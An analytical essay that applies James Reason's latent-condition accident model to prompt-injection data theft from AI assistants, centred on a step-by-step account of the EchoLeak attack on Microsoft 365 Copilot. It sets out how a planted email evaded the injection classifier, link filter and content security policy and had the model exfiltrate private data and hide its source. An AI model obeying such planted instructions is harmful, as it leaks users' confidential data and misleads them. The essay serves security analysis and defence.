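# Latent conditions and active failures when attackers exploit AI assistants

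## Reason's accident model and data theft by prompt injection

AI assistants built on language models read people's email and documents and often act for them, so an attacker can misuse one by planting text where it will read it. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions meant for the assistant. The assistant follows them, finds a confidential file in the employee's folders and sends its contents to a server the stranger controls. An investigator must then decide what failed. The stranger intended the theft, the employee did nothing unusual, and the assistant handled text much as its developers had built it to. Months earlier, people at the vendor had decided that one product should read outside mail, open internal files and fetch pictures from the web, and others had written a filter that let the message pass.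 All of these contributed to the leak, and what the vendor repairs will depend on which of them the investigator calls the failure.

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) divided the human contributions to accidents into active and latent failures. Active failures do harm at once and are usually the acts of people operating a system, while latent failures lie in the system until something triggers them. He later renamed latent failures "latent conditions". Investigators in aviation, health care and the process industries have since adopted his scheme. He devised it with reactors, ships and aircraft in mind, where hardly anyone wants an accident to happen, and it is not obvious where the stranger's email fits.

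### Instructions and data in one stream

The email in the example carries a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and generates a continuation. When the employee asks for a summary, the assistant's software builds that sequence by joining the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the emails. The attack depends on the stranger's text reaching the model in the same form as the employee's request. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the parts as "glued together into a sequence of tokens", and argues that the model cannot reliably rank the importance of instructions by their origin.

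Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and modelled it on SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can make the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text. Developers also cannot just remove the models' tendency to follow instructions in ordinary language, because the models are useful for that very reason.

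The result also varies from one run to the next. A vendor can lower the chance of a successful attack by telling the model, in its standing instructions, to ignore any commands in emails. Willison doubts that anyone could trust such a measure to work every time, given the endless ways to phrase a malicious instruction. Because results vary, if the investigator replays the stranger's message and the assistant ignores it, she has not shown that the message was harmless on the day of the incident.

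Security researchers distinguish direct from indirect injection by the route the text takes. In direct injection, the attacker types to the assistant, as when a customer talks a shop's chatbot out of its operator's rules. In indirect injection, the text arrives inside something the assistant reads for somebody else, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or an image. The difference matters for theft because an indirect attacker uses the victim's access, whereas a person who types to an assistant can usually reach only the data it would show that person anyway. The indirect attacker needs no account on the victim's system, only a way to send it a message. Willison complains that many people now take "prompt injection" to mean directly tricking a model into doing something embarrassing, and so overlook the mixing of trusted and untrusted text for which he coined the name.

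### How the data leaves

An attacker can use planted instructions to steal private data only if there is a way to move the data to a place the attacker can read. Security specialists call moving the data this way exfiltration. Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless, but the common ones all involve a request to an outside server, through a link, an image or a tool.

A web address can carry extra text after the name of the site, and whoever runs the site can read that text in the log of incoming requests. If an assistant writes a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address, the attacker receives the data when the user clicks. An image needs no click, because the program that displays the assistant's answer fetches the image from its address automatically. An assistant that can send mail, call an outside service or write to a shared workspace can also send the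 data directly through a tool call. Images and tool calls therefore make zero-click attacks possible, which need no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant (unless the product stops to ask for confirmation). After an image attack, an investigator may have no user action to examine, whereas a link attack involves at least a click.

What Willison added to this was a short statement of when theft becomes possible. An assistant is open to it when the assistant combines three things:

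- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any channel by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model; and
- the ability to communicate with the outside world.

Customers want each of these features, and access to private data is often the reason they install the assistant. The danger comes from combining them. A mail assistant with no outward channel may still mislead its user about a message's contents, but it cannot send a file to a stranger.

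Sometimes a single component supplies all three. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for attaching tools to assistants. It could read problem reports that anyone may file on a public project, read the user's private code, and propose changes in a way that exposed that code. In other cases the user assembles the combination, by attaching a mail tool from one supplier and a web tool from another. Willison argues that the vendors can then do nothing to protect the user, who has made the design decision without realizing it, perhaps weeks before the theft.

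There is quite strong evidence that the problem is general. Willison lists reports against fourteen products between April 2023 and February 2025, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack, Mistral's Le Chat, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS. He adds three more from the weeks before he wrote in June 2025: the GitHub connector, GitLab's Duo chatbot and Microsoft 365 Copilot (the EchoLeak flaw). These researchers' reports of working exploits show that companies with very different products kept shipping the same weakness, but they don't show how often thieves have used it.

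According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. The model may still follow planted instructions as readily as before, but it can't send out the data it finds. He has little faith in products that claim to detect malicious text. Their makers advertise that they catch about 95% of attacks, which he regards as a failing grade in web security. As of mid-2025, he knew of no fully reliable prevention. He thought the most promising work came from researchers who accept that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions and who restrict what it can do after it reads untrusted text.

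### Active failures, latent failures and local triggers

Reason had started from several disasters: the gas leak at the Bhopal chemical plant, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor, the capsize of a ferry at Zeebrugge and the fire at King's Cross underground station in London. All of these systems had elaborate safety devices, which failed only when several causal sequences coincided, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Many of the root causes had been present long before anyone could have recognised that an accident was developing. He also thought that adding layers of automatic protection to a system made it harder for the people in control to see what was going on inside it.

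Reason drew his distinction from these cases. Active failures are "those errors and violations having an immediate adverse effect", and he generally associated them with front-line operators such as control room staff, ships' crews, train drivers and pilots. The errors may be slips, where the person does something they didn't intend; lapses of memory; or mistakes, where the person carries out a plan that is wrong. In a violation, the person breaks the rules. Reason called all of these unsafe acts.

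Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damaging consequences may stay hidden for a long time. For Reason, their defining feature is that they were in the system well before the accident sequence began. They come mostly from people at a distance from the controls: designers, senior decision makers, regulators, managers and maintenance staff. Reason writes that they become evident only when they combine with "local triggering factors ...".

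In that definition, active failures are one item in an open list of triggers. A broken component or an unusual state of the system can also complete an accident sequence, without anyone at the front line having made an error or broken a rule. Reason's examples of unusual states include the low temperature on the night before the Challenger launch. An investigator who shows that the stranger's email set off the leak has therefore shown that it was a local trigger, but she would need a further argument about the sender and the kind of act he committed to show that it was an active failure. In 2000 Reason wrote that latent conditions combine with "active failures and local triggers", as if the two were separate, but under either wording a trigger need not be an active failure.

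The Zeebrugge ferry disaster involved both active and latent failures. The Herald of Free Enterprise, a roll-on/roll-off passenger ferry, flooded and capsized off the Belgian port on 6 March 1987. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), the British government's summary, says the accident killed 193 people; Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal investigation, listed 188 confirmed deaths in his report that September. The ship had left harbour with its bow doors open, which Reason attributes to a "bizarre combination of active failures" among the crew. But the crew was also overworked and short-staffed, and managers were pressing hard for ships to keep to a tight schedule for docking at Dover. These latent failures were present before the ship sailed. The ferry was also trimmed nose-down because an unusually high tide had coincided with unsuitable docking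 facilities. The facilities had presumably been unsuitable for some time, so they too count as a latent failure. The tide helped create the conditions in which the ship sank, although it was nobody's error.

In Reason's summary, Sheen concluded that the people on the spot had inherited defects created by poor design, conflicting goals and bad management. An inquiry that examined only the open doors would have accurately described the crew's part but left the staffing and the schedule unchanged.

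Reason compared dormant weaknesses in a system to pathogens in the human body, which cause disease when they combine with outside factors such as stress or toxins. From this comparison, he assumed that the more pathogens a system contains, the more likely some set of them will meet the triggers it needs, and that people high in an organisation have more opportunity to create them than people lower down. In his view, nobody can foresee all the triggers, "though some could and should be anticipated", but someone with access to the system and knowledge of it can assess the pathogens in advance. He also thought that simpler systems would need fewer pathogens for an accident because they have fewer defences. An assistant with a single filter between outside mail and a company's files is simple in that sense, even if its model is complicated.

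Reason called the metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and its terms unacceptably vague. He said the idea would be no better than accident proneness, a largely discredited theory that some people are by nature liable to accidents, if analysts could identify latent failures only in retrospect, for one accident in one system. He wanted a generic set of indicators that had a demonstrated connection to accidents and that an inspector could apply across many systems.

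Willison's three conditions meet part of that demand, if they count as latent failures. They apply across vendors, and anyone can check a product for them before an attack without knowing what the attacker will write. The demonstrated connection is weaker, because a list of products that researchers have broken into does not show how many products with the same three conditions have never leaked anything. A vendor therefore cannot use the list to estimate how much the combination raises the risk.

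### From failures to conditions

In 1990 Reason traced latent failures chiefly to "the errors of high-level decision makers". Ten years later, in *Human error*, an article for doctors in the *BMJ*, he wrote of latent conditions instead. He did not comment there on the change of word, but his account of their origins explains it. Latent conditions arise from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and top management, and such decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be".

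In his earlier paper, Reason observed that every organisation has to divide limited money, people and time between production and safety. Resources put into production have fairly certain results and bring quick, clear feedback, while feedback on safety is intermittent, often deceptive, and sometimes persuasive only after a disaster. Managers in that position will make choices that are defensible at the time but leave a weakness behind. A vendor that lets its assistant display images from the web gives users something they want, and it may have had no particular reason, when it made the decision, to think that images could be used to send data out. The word "condition" allows an investigator to record the decision as part of the cause without accusing anyone of an error.

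However, Reason holds that all strategic decisions of this kind have the potential to introduce pathogens, so the category of pathogens might include every decision a company ever made. The category doesn't help explain a leak until the investigator can say which of those decisions made a difference to it.

Reason describes two ways in which latent conditions do harm. They can create workplace conditions that provoke errors, such as time pressure, fatigue or inadequate equipment. Overwork, for example, may explain why a sailor forgets a door. They can also create long-lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts or procedures that nobody can follow. In the example of the stolen file, the employee forgot nothing, and the design decisions did their damage mainly in the second way, by leaving gaps in the protection.

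Reason is best known for comparing the defences of a hazardous technology to slices of Swiss cheese. Some of these protective layers are engineered (alarms, barriers, automatic shutdowns), some rely on the people at work, and others are procedures. Each layer has holes, but unlike the holes in cheese, they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer normally does no harm because the next layer stops the hazard. Harm comes when the holes in many layers "momentarily line up" and let the hazard reach a victim. Active failures and latent conditions create the holes, and nearly all adverse events involve both. An active failure usually opens a hole for a short time, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another, while a latent condition may keep one open for years.

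*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzée and Le Coze, 2020) traces how the picture developed through Reason's publications from the early 1970s to the 2000s. In the 1990 version, Reason drew five planes, one behind the other, instead of slices of cheese. They represented the elements of any productive system: decision makers, line management, preconditions (reliable equipment and a skilled workforce), productive activities, and defences. The effects of a bad decision at the top changed form as they passed through the planes, until they met an unsafe act and then the defences at the end. In the later drawing, all the slices are defences.

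The two drawings suit different inquiries. An investigator of the stolen file could use the planes to trace the leak back to the manager who wanted the assistant released by the spring. She could use the slices to list the barriers between the stranger's email and his server, and find out why each one let the data through. She would need both for a full account, because a list of holes would not show who left them there.

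Reason used the Swiss cheese model to argue against the "person approach", which explains accidents by individuals' carelessness or recklessness and responds with discipline, retraining and blame. He acknowledged that blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying, legally convenient, and useful to managers who want to shield the institution from responsibility. His system approach expects people to make errors and treats those errors as consequences of the system they work in. After an accident, he wrote, the important issue is "not who blundered, but how and why the defences failed".

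Applied to the stolen file, that advice would lead the investigator to examine the filter, the access rights and the loading of images. It leaves open what she should do about the stranger, who acted deliberately. The case for looking past the individual rests partly on the claim that most unsafe acts are blameless. Reason reports that reviewers judged about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance blameless. A thief is not blameless, but the defences he got past may be just as worth studying.

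### What the nuclear data covered

Reason supported his emphasis on latent failures with figures from the nuclear power industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs an event reporting network for utilities in the United States and abroad, analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. It identified 387 root causes, a little over two per event, and sorted them as follows.

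| Category | Share of root causes |
|---|---|
| Human performance problems | 52% |
| Design deficiencies | 33% |
| Manufacturing deficiencies | 7% |
| External causes | 3% |
| Other or unknown | 5% |

Reason concluded that people had caused at least 92% of the root causes (the sum of the top three rows), and that operators had initiated only about 8%. The rest came mostly from maintenance and from decisions by managers and organisations. He does not show how he arrived at the 8%, but it matches one line in INPO's finer breakdown. "Failure to follow procedures" makes up 16% of the human performance problems, and 16% of 52% is just over 8%. If that is the source, the figure is somewhat low, because lack of knowledge or training accounts for another 18% of the human performance problems and miscommunication for 6%, and some of those cases must have involved operators at the controls. Even if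 all of them did, the operators' share would rise only to about 21%, and his main point would still hold, at least for the causes that INPO's analysts thought worth recording.

The figures describe equipment faults and human error at power stations. Digests that the American nuclear regulator issued in the same period are separate from INPO's collection, but they give an idea of the events plants were reporting. One digest (NRC, 1984) reports that on 17 March 1984 the operator of San Onofre Unit 3 discovered locked-shut valves in both containment spray systems, which cool the reactor building after an accident. The plant had run like that for about 13 days, at up to full power. In Reason's terms, this was a latent failure that was never triggered. The issue for the preceding two months (NRC, 1984) covers a blackout that resulted from incorrect wiring, the loss of both standby gas treatment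 systems at a plant, and a winter of cold-weather problems.

INPO's analysts may have meant weather of that kind by "external causes", but Reason does not define the category, and he lists none for sabotage or any other deliberate attack. If an outsider had caused one of the 180 events on purpose, readers could not tell from the table. The 3% therefore does not indicate how much of a data theft an investigator should attribute to the person who sent the email, and the 8% comes from plants whose operators, as far as the categories show, had no adversary.

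## The EchoLeak flaw sorted by Reason's terms

Reason's terms need testing on a case that includes an adversary, and EchoLeak is suitable because researchers published the whole attack sequence. Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, gave that name to a zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. The group reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

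*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the first-hand, step-by-step account of the attack, written by the head of the lab. His group also develops protection against such attacks, which gives him a reason to stress how serious this one was, but Microsoft also rated the flaw "critical", at 9.3 out of 10, in the public vulnerability record that GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retold the attack a few months later as an academic case study. It used only public data and did not reproduce the attack, so it doesn't independently confirm that the attack works.

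Aim's researchers demonstrated the theft, and there is no public report of a real one. In a statement to Fortune (2025), Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the problem "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". The copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists "Exploited" as "No". Ravia first writes that Aim is "not aware of any customers being impacted to date", and later that Microsoft has confirmed none were affected. Gruss, of Aim Security, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of anyone targeting a customer. His wording is safer because neither Ravia nor the advisory explains how Microsoft checked, and the attack was designed to go unnoticed by the user.

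Strictly, EchoLeak was a near miss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites OECD definitions under which an AI incident leads to harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. On the public evidence EchoLeak was a hazard, although the paper's case study is headed "EchoLeak Incident". Reason's scheme still applies. The locked valves at San Onofre were a latent failure that nothing triggered, whereas in EchoLeak Aim's researchers supplied the trigger themselves. An investigator can follow their sequence from end to end, but the attacker was a research team and the victim is hypothetical.

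### From the email to the outgoing request

The attack began with an email that could come from any address outside the victim's organisation. It contained text but no attachment, and Reddy and Gujral assume that ordinary spam and malware filters would have let it through.

Microsoft had built a classifier to catch prompt injections before they reached Copilot's model. The researchers got past it by writing their instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia considers such messages inherently hard to detect, since they read like requests from one colleague to another. He adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, so developers have too little data to train a classifier.

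Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which other software searches the employer's data for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The email therefore had no effect until the user asked a question that led the software to select it. To make that more likely, the researchers wrote a long message that touched on many subjects employees ask about. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, so they were partly guessing, but in their tests the search selected the email for questions on various topics. Ravia doesn't give a success rate.

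Once the software had selected the email, the model's input contained both the attacker's text and private material. According to Ravia, the attacker could obtain anything in that input, including the earlier conversation, the documents retrieved for the question and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The user's question therefore affected what the attacker obtained as well as when. A question about parental leave might retrieve the email along with nothing more sensitive than the leave policy. Reddy and Gujral's diagram of the attack shows the user asking for sensitive information, but in the text they treat a request to summarise recent emails as enough.

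The model then followed the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in its input and writing it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text causes a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to an older kind of attack, in which a program with few privileges gets a more privileged one to open files for it.

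Two more defences stood between the model's answer and the attacker. The first was a filter that removed links to outside sites before the user could click them. It recognised the usual notation for a link but missed a second standard notation, which puts the address on a line of its own. The researchers could use this gap to steal data, but only if the user clicked the link. They then had the model write an image in the same notation, which removed the need for a click.

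The other defence was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images on Copilot's page. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked requests to it. The researchers searched the permitted sites for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to a site the attacker controlled. A second service, in the messaging product Teams, worked without an invitation. The browser requested an image from the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the private data.

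The email also included an instruction not to mention it in the answer. Copilot normally cites its sources, but here it left the email out. Reddy and Gujral think the user would have noticed only what looked like a broken link or image.

### Ten factors and the decisions behind them

The table lists the factors in roughly the order they mattered. "Leak" means private data reaches the attacker by any route the researchers described, with or without a click. "By" before a date in the second column means the factor arose no later than that date.

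| Factor | When it came into being | Whose decision it reflects | Defence concerned | Would the leak have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email | Before the user's question | The attacker's | Ordinary mail filtering | No |
| Adoption of Copilot | When the employer switched it on | The customer's managers' | Access rights | No |
| Outside mail and private data in one model input | By February 2024 | Microsoft's product designers' | Separation of outside from internal content (missing) | No |
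| Gap in the classifier | By January 2025 | Microsoft's classifier developers' | Input classifier | Not with this email; perhaps with another |
| The user's question | Day of the leak | The employee's | None | No, but many other questions would have served |
| The model's compliance | Tendency: in training. Act: day of the leak | The model's developers' and Microsoft's | Any resistance trained into the model | No |
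| Gap in the link filter | By January 2025 | Microsoft's filter developers' | Link filter | No |
| Automatic loading of images | By January 2025 | Microsoft's interface designers' | None | Yes, if the user clicked a link |
| Teams service on the list of permitted sites | By January 2025 | Whoever approved the list | Content security policy | Yes, by a click or through SharePoint |
| Omission of the email from the sources | Day of the leak | The attacker's and Microsoft's designers' | References to sources | Yes |

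*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack that used an email to make Copilot retrieve sensitive information from the user's inbox and put it in a link for the user to click. Researchers found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Copilot was therefore reading strangers' mail alongside private mail almost a year before Aim reported EchoLeak. The January 2025 dates show only that the weakness existed when Aim's researchers used it.

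The customer's managers appear in only one row, and they may have had few choices. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Gruss said that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which could suggest that another configuration was safer. Reddy and Gujral relay a report that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. If customers had no such option before, they could protect themselves only by not using the assistant or by giving it less to read.

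The third column lists mostly groups of people, because the published accounts contain almost nothing about individual decisions. The list of permitted sites is the best documented, since Ravia prints it. It has 29 distinct entries, 14 of which appear twice. Perhaps someone merged two older lists without removing the duplicates, but an outsider can't tell who did it, or whether anyone checked what the Teams service would fetch. Microsoft describes the flaw in one sentence of its advisory and mentions no design decision there.

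Ezell and colleagues make a similar complaint about the lack of information on the assistant's behaviour. Public advisories, they write, leave out the sensitive details that would show how and why Copilot complied, and the design of the software around the model is not public. They want investigators to have detailed activity logs, any reasoning text the model generated, and the documentation and change history of Microsoft's defences. Those records would help fill in the sixth row of the table but would help less with the rows above and below it. For those rows, an investigator using Reason's scheme would also want to know what managers had asked for, what they had been told about the February 2024 flaw, and how often they thought it acceptable for the classifier to miss an attack. Sheen's inquiry into the Zeebrugge sinking could examine the ferry company's staffing and timetable, whereas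 the public evidence on EchoLeak covers only the product.

### Whether each factor was necessary

Reason held that the causes of a disaster are "each necessary but none sufficient" to breach the defences. Cook (1998) made much the same claim in *How Complex Systems Fail* about the small failures that combine into a catastrophe. The last column of the table tests this claim.

Reason's point about sufficiency fits EchoLeak well, because no single weakness was enough to leak data. An email full of instructions for an AI assistant is harmless to someone who doesn't have one. A service that fetches images from outside addresses leaks nothing until someone puts a secret into an address. Even though the model followed the instructions, it would have produced only an odd answer if the filter had removed the link.

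The necessity test fits less well, since three of the ten rows fail it. Leaving the email out of the sources helped to hide the theft but was not necessary for it, because the browser requested the image as soon as the answer appeared. Citing the email would have alerted the user only after the data had gone. An investigator might still want to record the omission, because it affects how long an attacker could continue unnoticed.

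The automatic images and the Teams service fail the test because the researchers had fallback routes. Without either one, an attacker could have used the link and waited for a click, and without the Teams service he could also have tried SharePoint. Thefts would still have been possible with the Teams route closed, but they would probably have been rarer, because both fallbacks depend on the user doing something more.

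Reason's claim holds if the investigator describes the event more narrowly, as data leaving through the Teams service without a click. The images and the Teams service were both necessary for that. Reason seldom had to choose between a narrow and a broad description in his examples, because accidents like the sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise happened once, in one way. EchoLeak was a method that an attacker could have repeated and varied. The narrow description explains how the demonstration worked, but the broad one is more useful for working out what an attacker could still have done after a repair.

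Some factors pass the test only as general types. The leak needed an email that the classifier would miss, but not this particular email. It also needed a question that would bring up the email, and the researchers had arranged for many questions to do so. The gap in the classifier is the hardest row to fill in. A classifier that caught this email would have stopped it, but nobody outside Microsoft knows how many rewordings an attacker would then have needed to get past it.

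These entries are inferences from Ravia's account. To test them, someone would have to remove one factor at a time and rerun the attack. Reddy and Gujral print a grid that resembles the results of such an experiment, rating eight protective measures against six steps of the attack. They caption it as theoretical. They write that a tick indicates full coverage "in our tests", but state among the paper's limitations that they ran no experiments.

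The grid also treats the steps separately, so it is a poor guide to which ones the attack needs in order to succeed. Reddy and Gujral expect that strictly separating outside text from the rest of the input will stop the scope violation, yet they mark the same measure as failing against the zero-click theft. If the separation reliably kept the model from obeying the email, the model would not put private data into an image address, and the attacker would receive nothing.

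Cook also wrote that the combination of failures is sufficient. That is doubtful here if the combination includes only the weaknesses, the email and the question, because the model might still ignore the email's instructions. The combination is sufficient only if it also includes the model's compliance as an event on a particular day, which is why the sixth row has two dates.

### Latent conditions and four candidate events

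Six rows are fairly clearly latent conditions: the adoption of Copilot, the mixing of outside mail with private data, the gap in the classifier, the gap in the link filter, the automatic loading of images and the Teams service on the list. All six existed before an attacker wrote anything, and they came from the kinds of people Reason expected to cause latent failures.

Three of the six are gaps in defences that Microsoft had built, and an investigator could draw them as holes in Reason's slices. The other three are the adoption of Copilot, the mixing of mail with private data and the loading of images. These are things that somebody wanted, so they fit better among the planes of Reason's earlier drawing.

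These conditions have also appeared in other products and at other times. On the day of EchoLeak's disclosure, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of earlier attacks on other products. Microsoft has since announced at least one more broadly similar flaw (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026).

Half of the sixth row is also a latent condition. The model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input came from its training, and Microsoft built Copilot around a model that had this tendency. Ravia identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4 and observes that the same ability made it good at both business tasks and carrying out an attacker's complicated instructions. The model left the email out of its sources because of the same compliance, so the omission needs no separate label.

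The events of the day are harder to sort. Reason's active failure is an error or violation, it has an immediate adverse effect, and it is usually the work of someone operating the system. The classifier's verdict and the retrieval of the email can be set aside, since the latent conditions already account for them and neither sent any data out. Four events remain, and each has some of the marks of an active failure:

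- The email was a deliberate act by a person who meant harm. But its sender did not operate the system, and the message could sit in the mailbox for days without effect.
- The user's question came from the person at the controls, and the leak followed within moments. The question itself was neither an error nor a breach of any rule.
- The model's compliance was the point at which the assistant stopped doing what its user wanted. It is uncertain whether "error" or "violation" can apply to a model. Ezell and colleagues leave open whether Copilot failed to tell the email's commands from the user's request, or identified them as malicious and carried them out anyway.
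- The automatic fetch had the most immediate effect, because it carried the data out. The browser was loading a picture from a permitted site, as its makers intended.

If an investigator requires all three marks of an active failure, none of the four candidates qualifies. EchoLeak is then a sequence of latent conditions with a local trigger and no active failure, which Reason's definitions allow. If she drops one of the marks, the answer depends on which one.

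The people who documented the flaw also had to decide whether to count the user's action as part of the attack. In the vulnerability record, Microsoft entered "none" under user interaction. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database did the same, although they rated the flaw lower, at 7.5. That entry leaves out the employee's question, presumably because asking questions is ordinary use of an assistant. Reddy and Gujral include it. Their description of the threat assumes that the victim will "at least occasionally invoke Copilot", since otherwise the email would never reach the model.

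## Whether the attacker's input is an active failure

Of the four events in the EchoLeak sequence that might count as active failures, the email is the obvious candidate. Somebody wrote it on purpose, and no data would have left without it. The argument for the label has two premises:

- An active failure is a human act with an immediate adverse effect on a system's defences.
- Sending the attacker's input is a human act with an immediate adverse effect on the assistant's defences.

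The two premises imply that sending the input is an active failure, but both are flawed.

### Errors, violations and the people who commit them

Reason defined active failures as errors and violations, which is narrower than "human act." If any human act counted, the employee's question to Copilot would also be an active failure, even though it was ordinary use of the assistant. Calling the attacker's input an active failure therefore requires showing that it was an error or a violation.

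A successful attacker's input is hard to classify as an error. A slip, a lapse or a mistake falls short of the person's own aims, and a thief whose email works has achieved his. The attack could still be another kind of failure, because people who break rules often get what they wanted. Reason (2008), in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, illustrates routine violations with walkers in a city park who leave the architect's paths and take a muddy short cut that gets them to the underground station every day.

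If the attacker's act belongs anywhere in the scheme, it belongs among the violations, and a violation requires a rule that applies to the person who breaks it. The crew of the Herald of Free Enterprise broke shipping regulations, and the railway shunters in Reason's chapter ignored a rule book. A thief who attacks an assistant has probably broken the criminal law, but the vendor gave him no procedure to follow. A violator need not be an employee, since Reason also includes motorists and people walking in a park. But they use the system whose rules they break, as does a customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore its operator's rules. A stranger who sends a message to somebody else's mailbox has a weaker connection to the system than any of them.

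Reason also restricted who can commit an active failure. In 1990 he "generally" associated active failures with front-line operators, which leaves room for exceptions. By 2000 he defined them as unsafe acts by people "in direct contact with the patient or system". *Active Error (or Active Failure)*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, places them at the point where a human meets some part of a larger system, and adds that they "almost always involve someone at the frontline". Its examples are pushing the wrong button and ignoring a warning light, both acts by someone operating equipment. An attacker's contact with an AI assistant is arguably less direct, although his words do end up in the model's input. He resembles someone who mails a forged prescription to a hospital, who may harm a patient without ever being at the bedside.

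The premise about the email's effect has a different fault. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, active failures make holes in the defences. For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed people who work on health care quality and found that few understood this. Of the 85 who called themselves very or quite familiar with the model, 26 identified an active error as one of the holes, while 24 thought it was the arrow passing through them. The respondents were volunteers, and Perneger himself decided which answers were right, but Reason's text supports him on this point.

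The email resembles the arrow that passes through the holes more than it resembles a hole. The gaps in Microsoft's classifier, link filter and list of permitted sites all existed before Aim's researchers wrote it. The instruction to leave the email out of Copilot's sources is an exception, because it disabled a safeguard that would otherwise have worked. However, that safeguard could only have alerted the user after the data had leaked. The email's wording may also have overcome any resistance to such instructions that the model had learned in training, but the published accounts don't show how much resistance there was. There is therefore little evidence that the email damaged a defence rather than just getting past several.

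### Sabotage by people outside the system

Reason describes most violations as "deliberate but non-malevolent", because the person means to break the rule but not to cause the bad outcome. He makes an exception for violations by "terrorists or saboteurs", so a malicious act can still be a violation in his scheme. Someone who calls the attacker's input an active failure can therefore argue that sabotage is a kind of violation, that violations are unsafe acts, and that unsafe acts are active failures. They can also point out that terrorists often come from outside the organisation they attack.

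*Violations*, a section of the US Coast Guard's guidance for marine investigators, defines sabotage as deliberately breaking a rule or work practice with the explicit purpose of causing damage, and credits the definition to Reason. Its example is a ship's engineers who built a pipe around the device that separates oil from waste water and pumped the oily water into the sea. They knew this was illegal, but heavy use of the separator would have cut their bonuses. The example fits the definition poorly, because the damage was a by-product of saving money. It also involves only crew members, so it doesn't show how to classify an outsider's actions.

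The textual support for extending sabotage to a stranger is thus little more than Reason's passing mention of terrorists. A better test is what an investigator gains by calling something a violation. In Reason's account, an investigator who does so then asks why a sensible person broke the rule, and the answer usually lies in the system. On the Herald of Free Enterprise, only two officers were available to supervise three widely spaced operations. The master assumed that the bow doors were shut unless someone told him otherwise, and managers had refused a request for warning lights on the bridge because of the expense. The company later fitted such lights to its other ferries for a few hundred pounds each. The railway shunters stood between moving wagons, where some of them died, because certain couplings were too short to join any other way.

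The same line of inquiry isn't useful with a thief, because the vendor didn't drive him to break the rules by giving him too much work or an impossible procedure. To reduce violations, James Reason recommends making compliance more rewarding, chiefly through workable procedures, rather than relying on stiffer penalties, but a vendor can't write a procedure that a thief would find worth following.

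Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform in which four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking. They were the workers' expectation that they would break rules, their opportunity to work in another way, their sense of their own skill, and the quality of planning. An employer can influence several of these. A vendor controls at most an attacker's opportunity, which consists of the gaps in the product. An investigator would examine those gaps anyway, as latent conditions, whether or not the attacker's email was called a violation.

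Sabotage covers an employee who plants instructions in a shared document to steal a colleague's files. He works in the system, his employer's rules apply to him, and an investigator could reasonably ask how the company came to give him both a motive and access. Extending the category to outsiders would not contradict anything Reason wrote, but most of the questions that made it useful would no longer apply.

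### The attacker as part of a dangerous world

Brostoff and Sasse (2001), in *Safe and Sound*, met this difficulty when they applied Reason's model to computer security. They objected to the common description of users as the weakest link, comparing it to the way investigators had once blamed pilots for accidents that bad design and poor training had made likely. The formal security models of the day specified what a system should enforce, for instance that no program may read data classified above its own level, but they could not explain why employees shared their passwords. Brostoff and Sasse thought Reason's model could. They treated the users of a large company's computers as the operators and renamed unsafe acts "unsecure acts".

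They define a violation as an intended action with a result "that the user wishes, but other people do not". Except for the word "user", this definition fits the thief, but they leave him out. They accept that safety failures are often accidents, whereas security breaches are often deliberate and therefore likely to happen again. But they argue that the difference shrinks if one assumes that the system "exists in a dangerous world" and studies the victim instead of the perpetrator.

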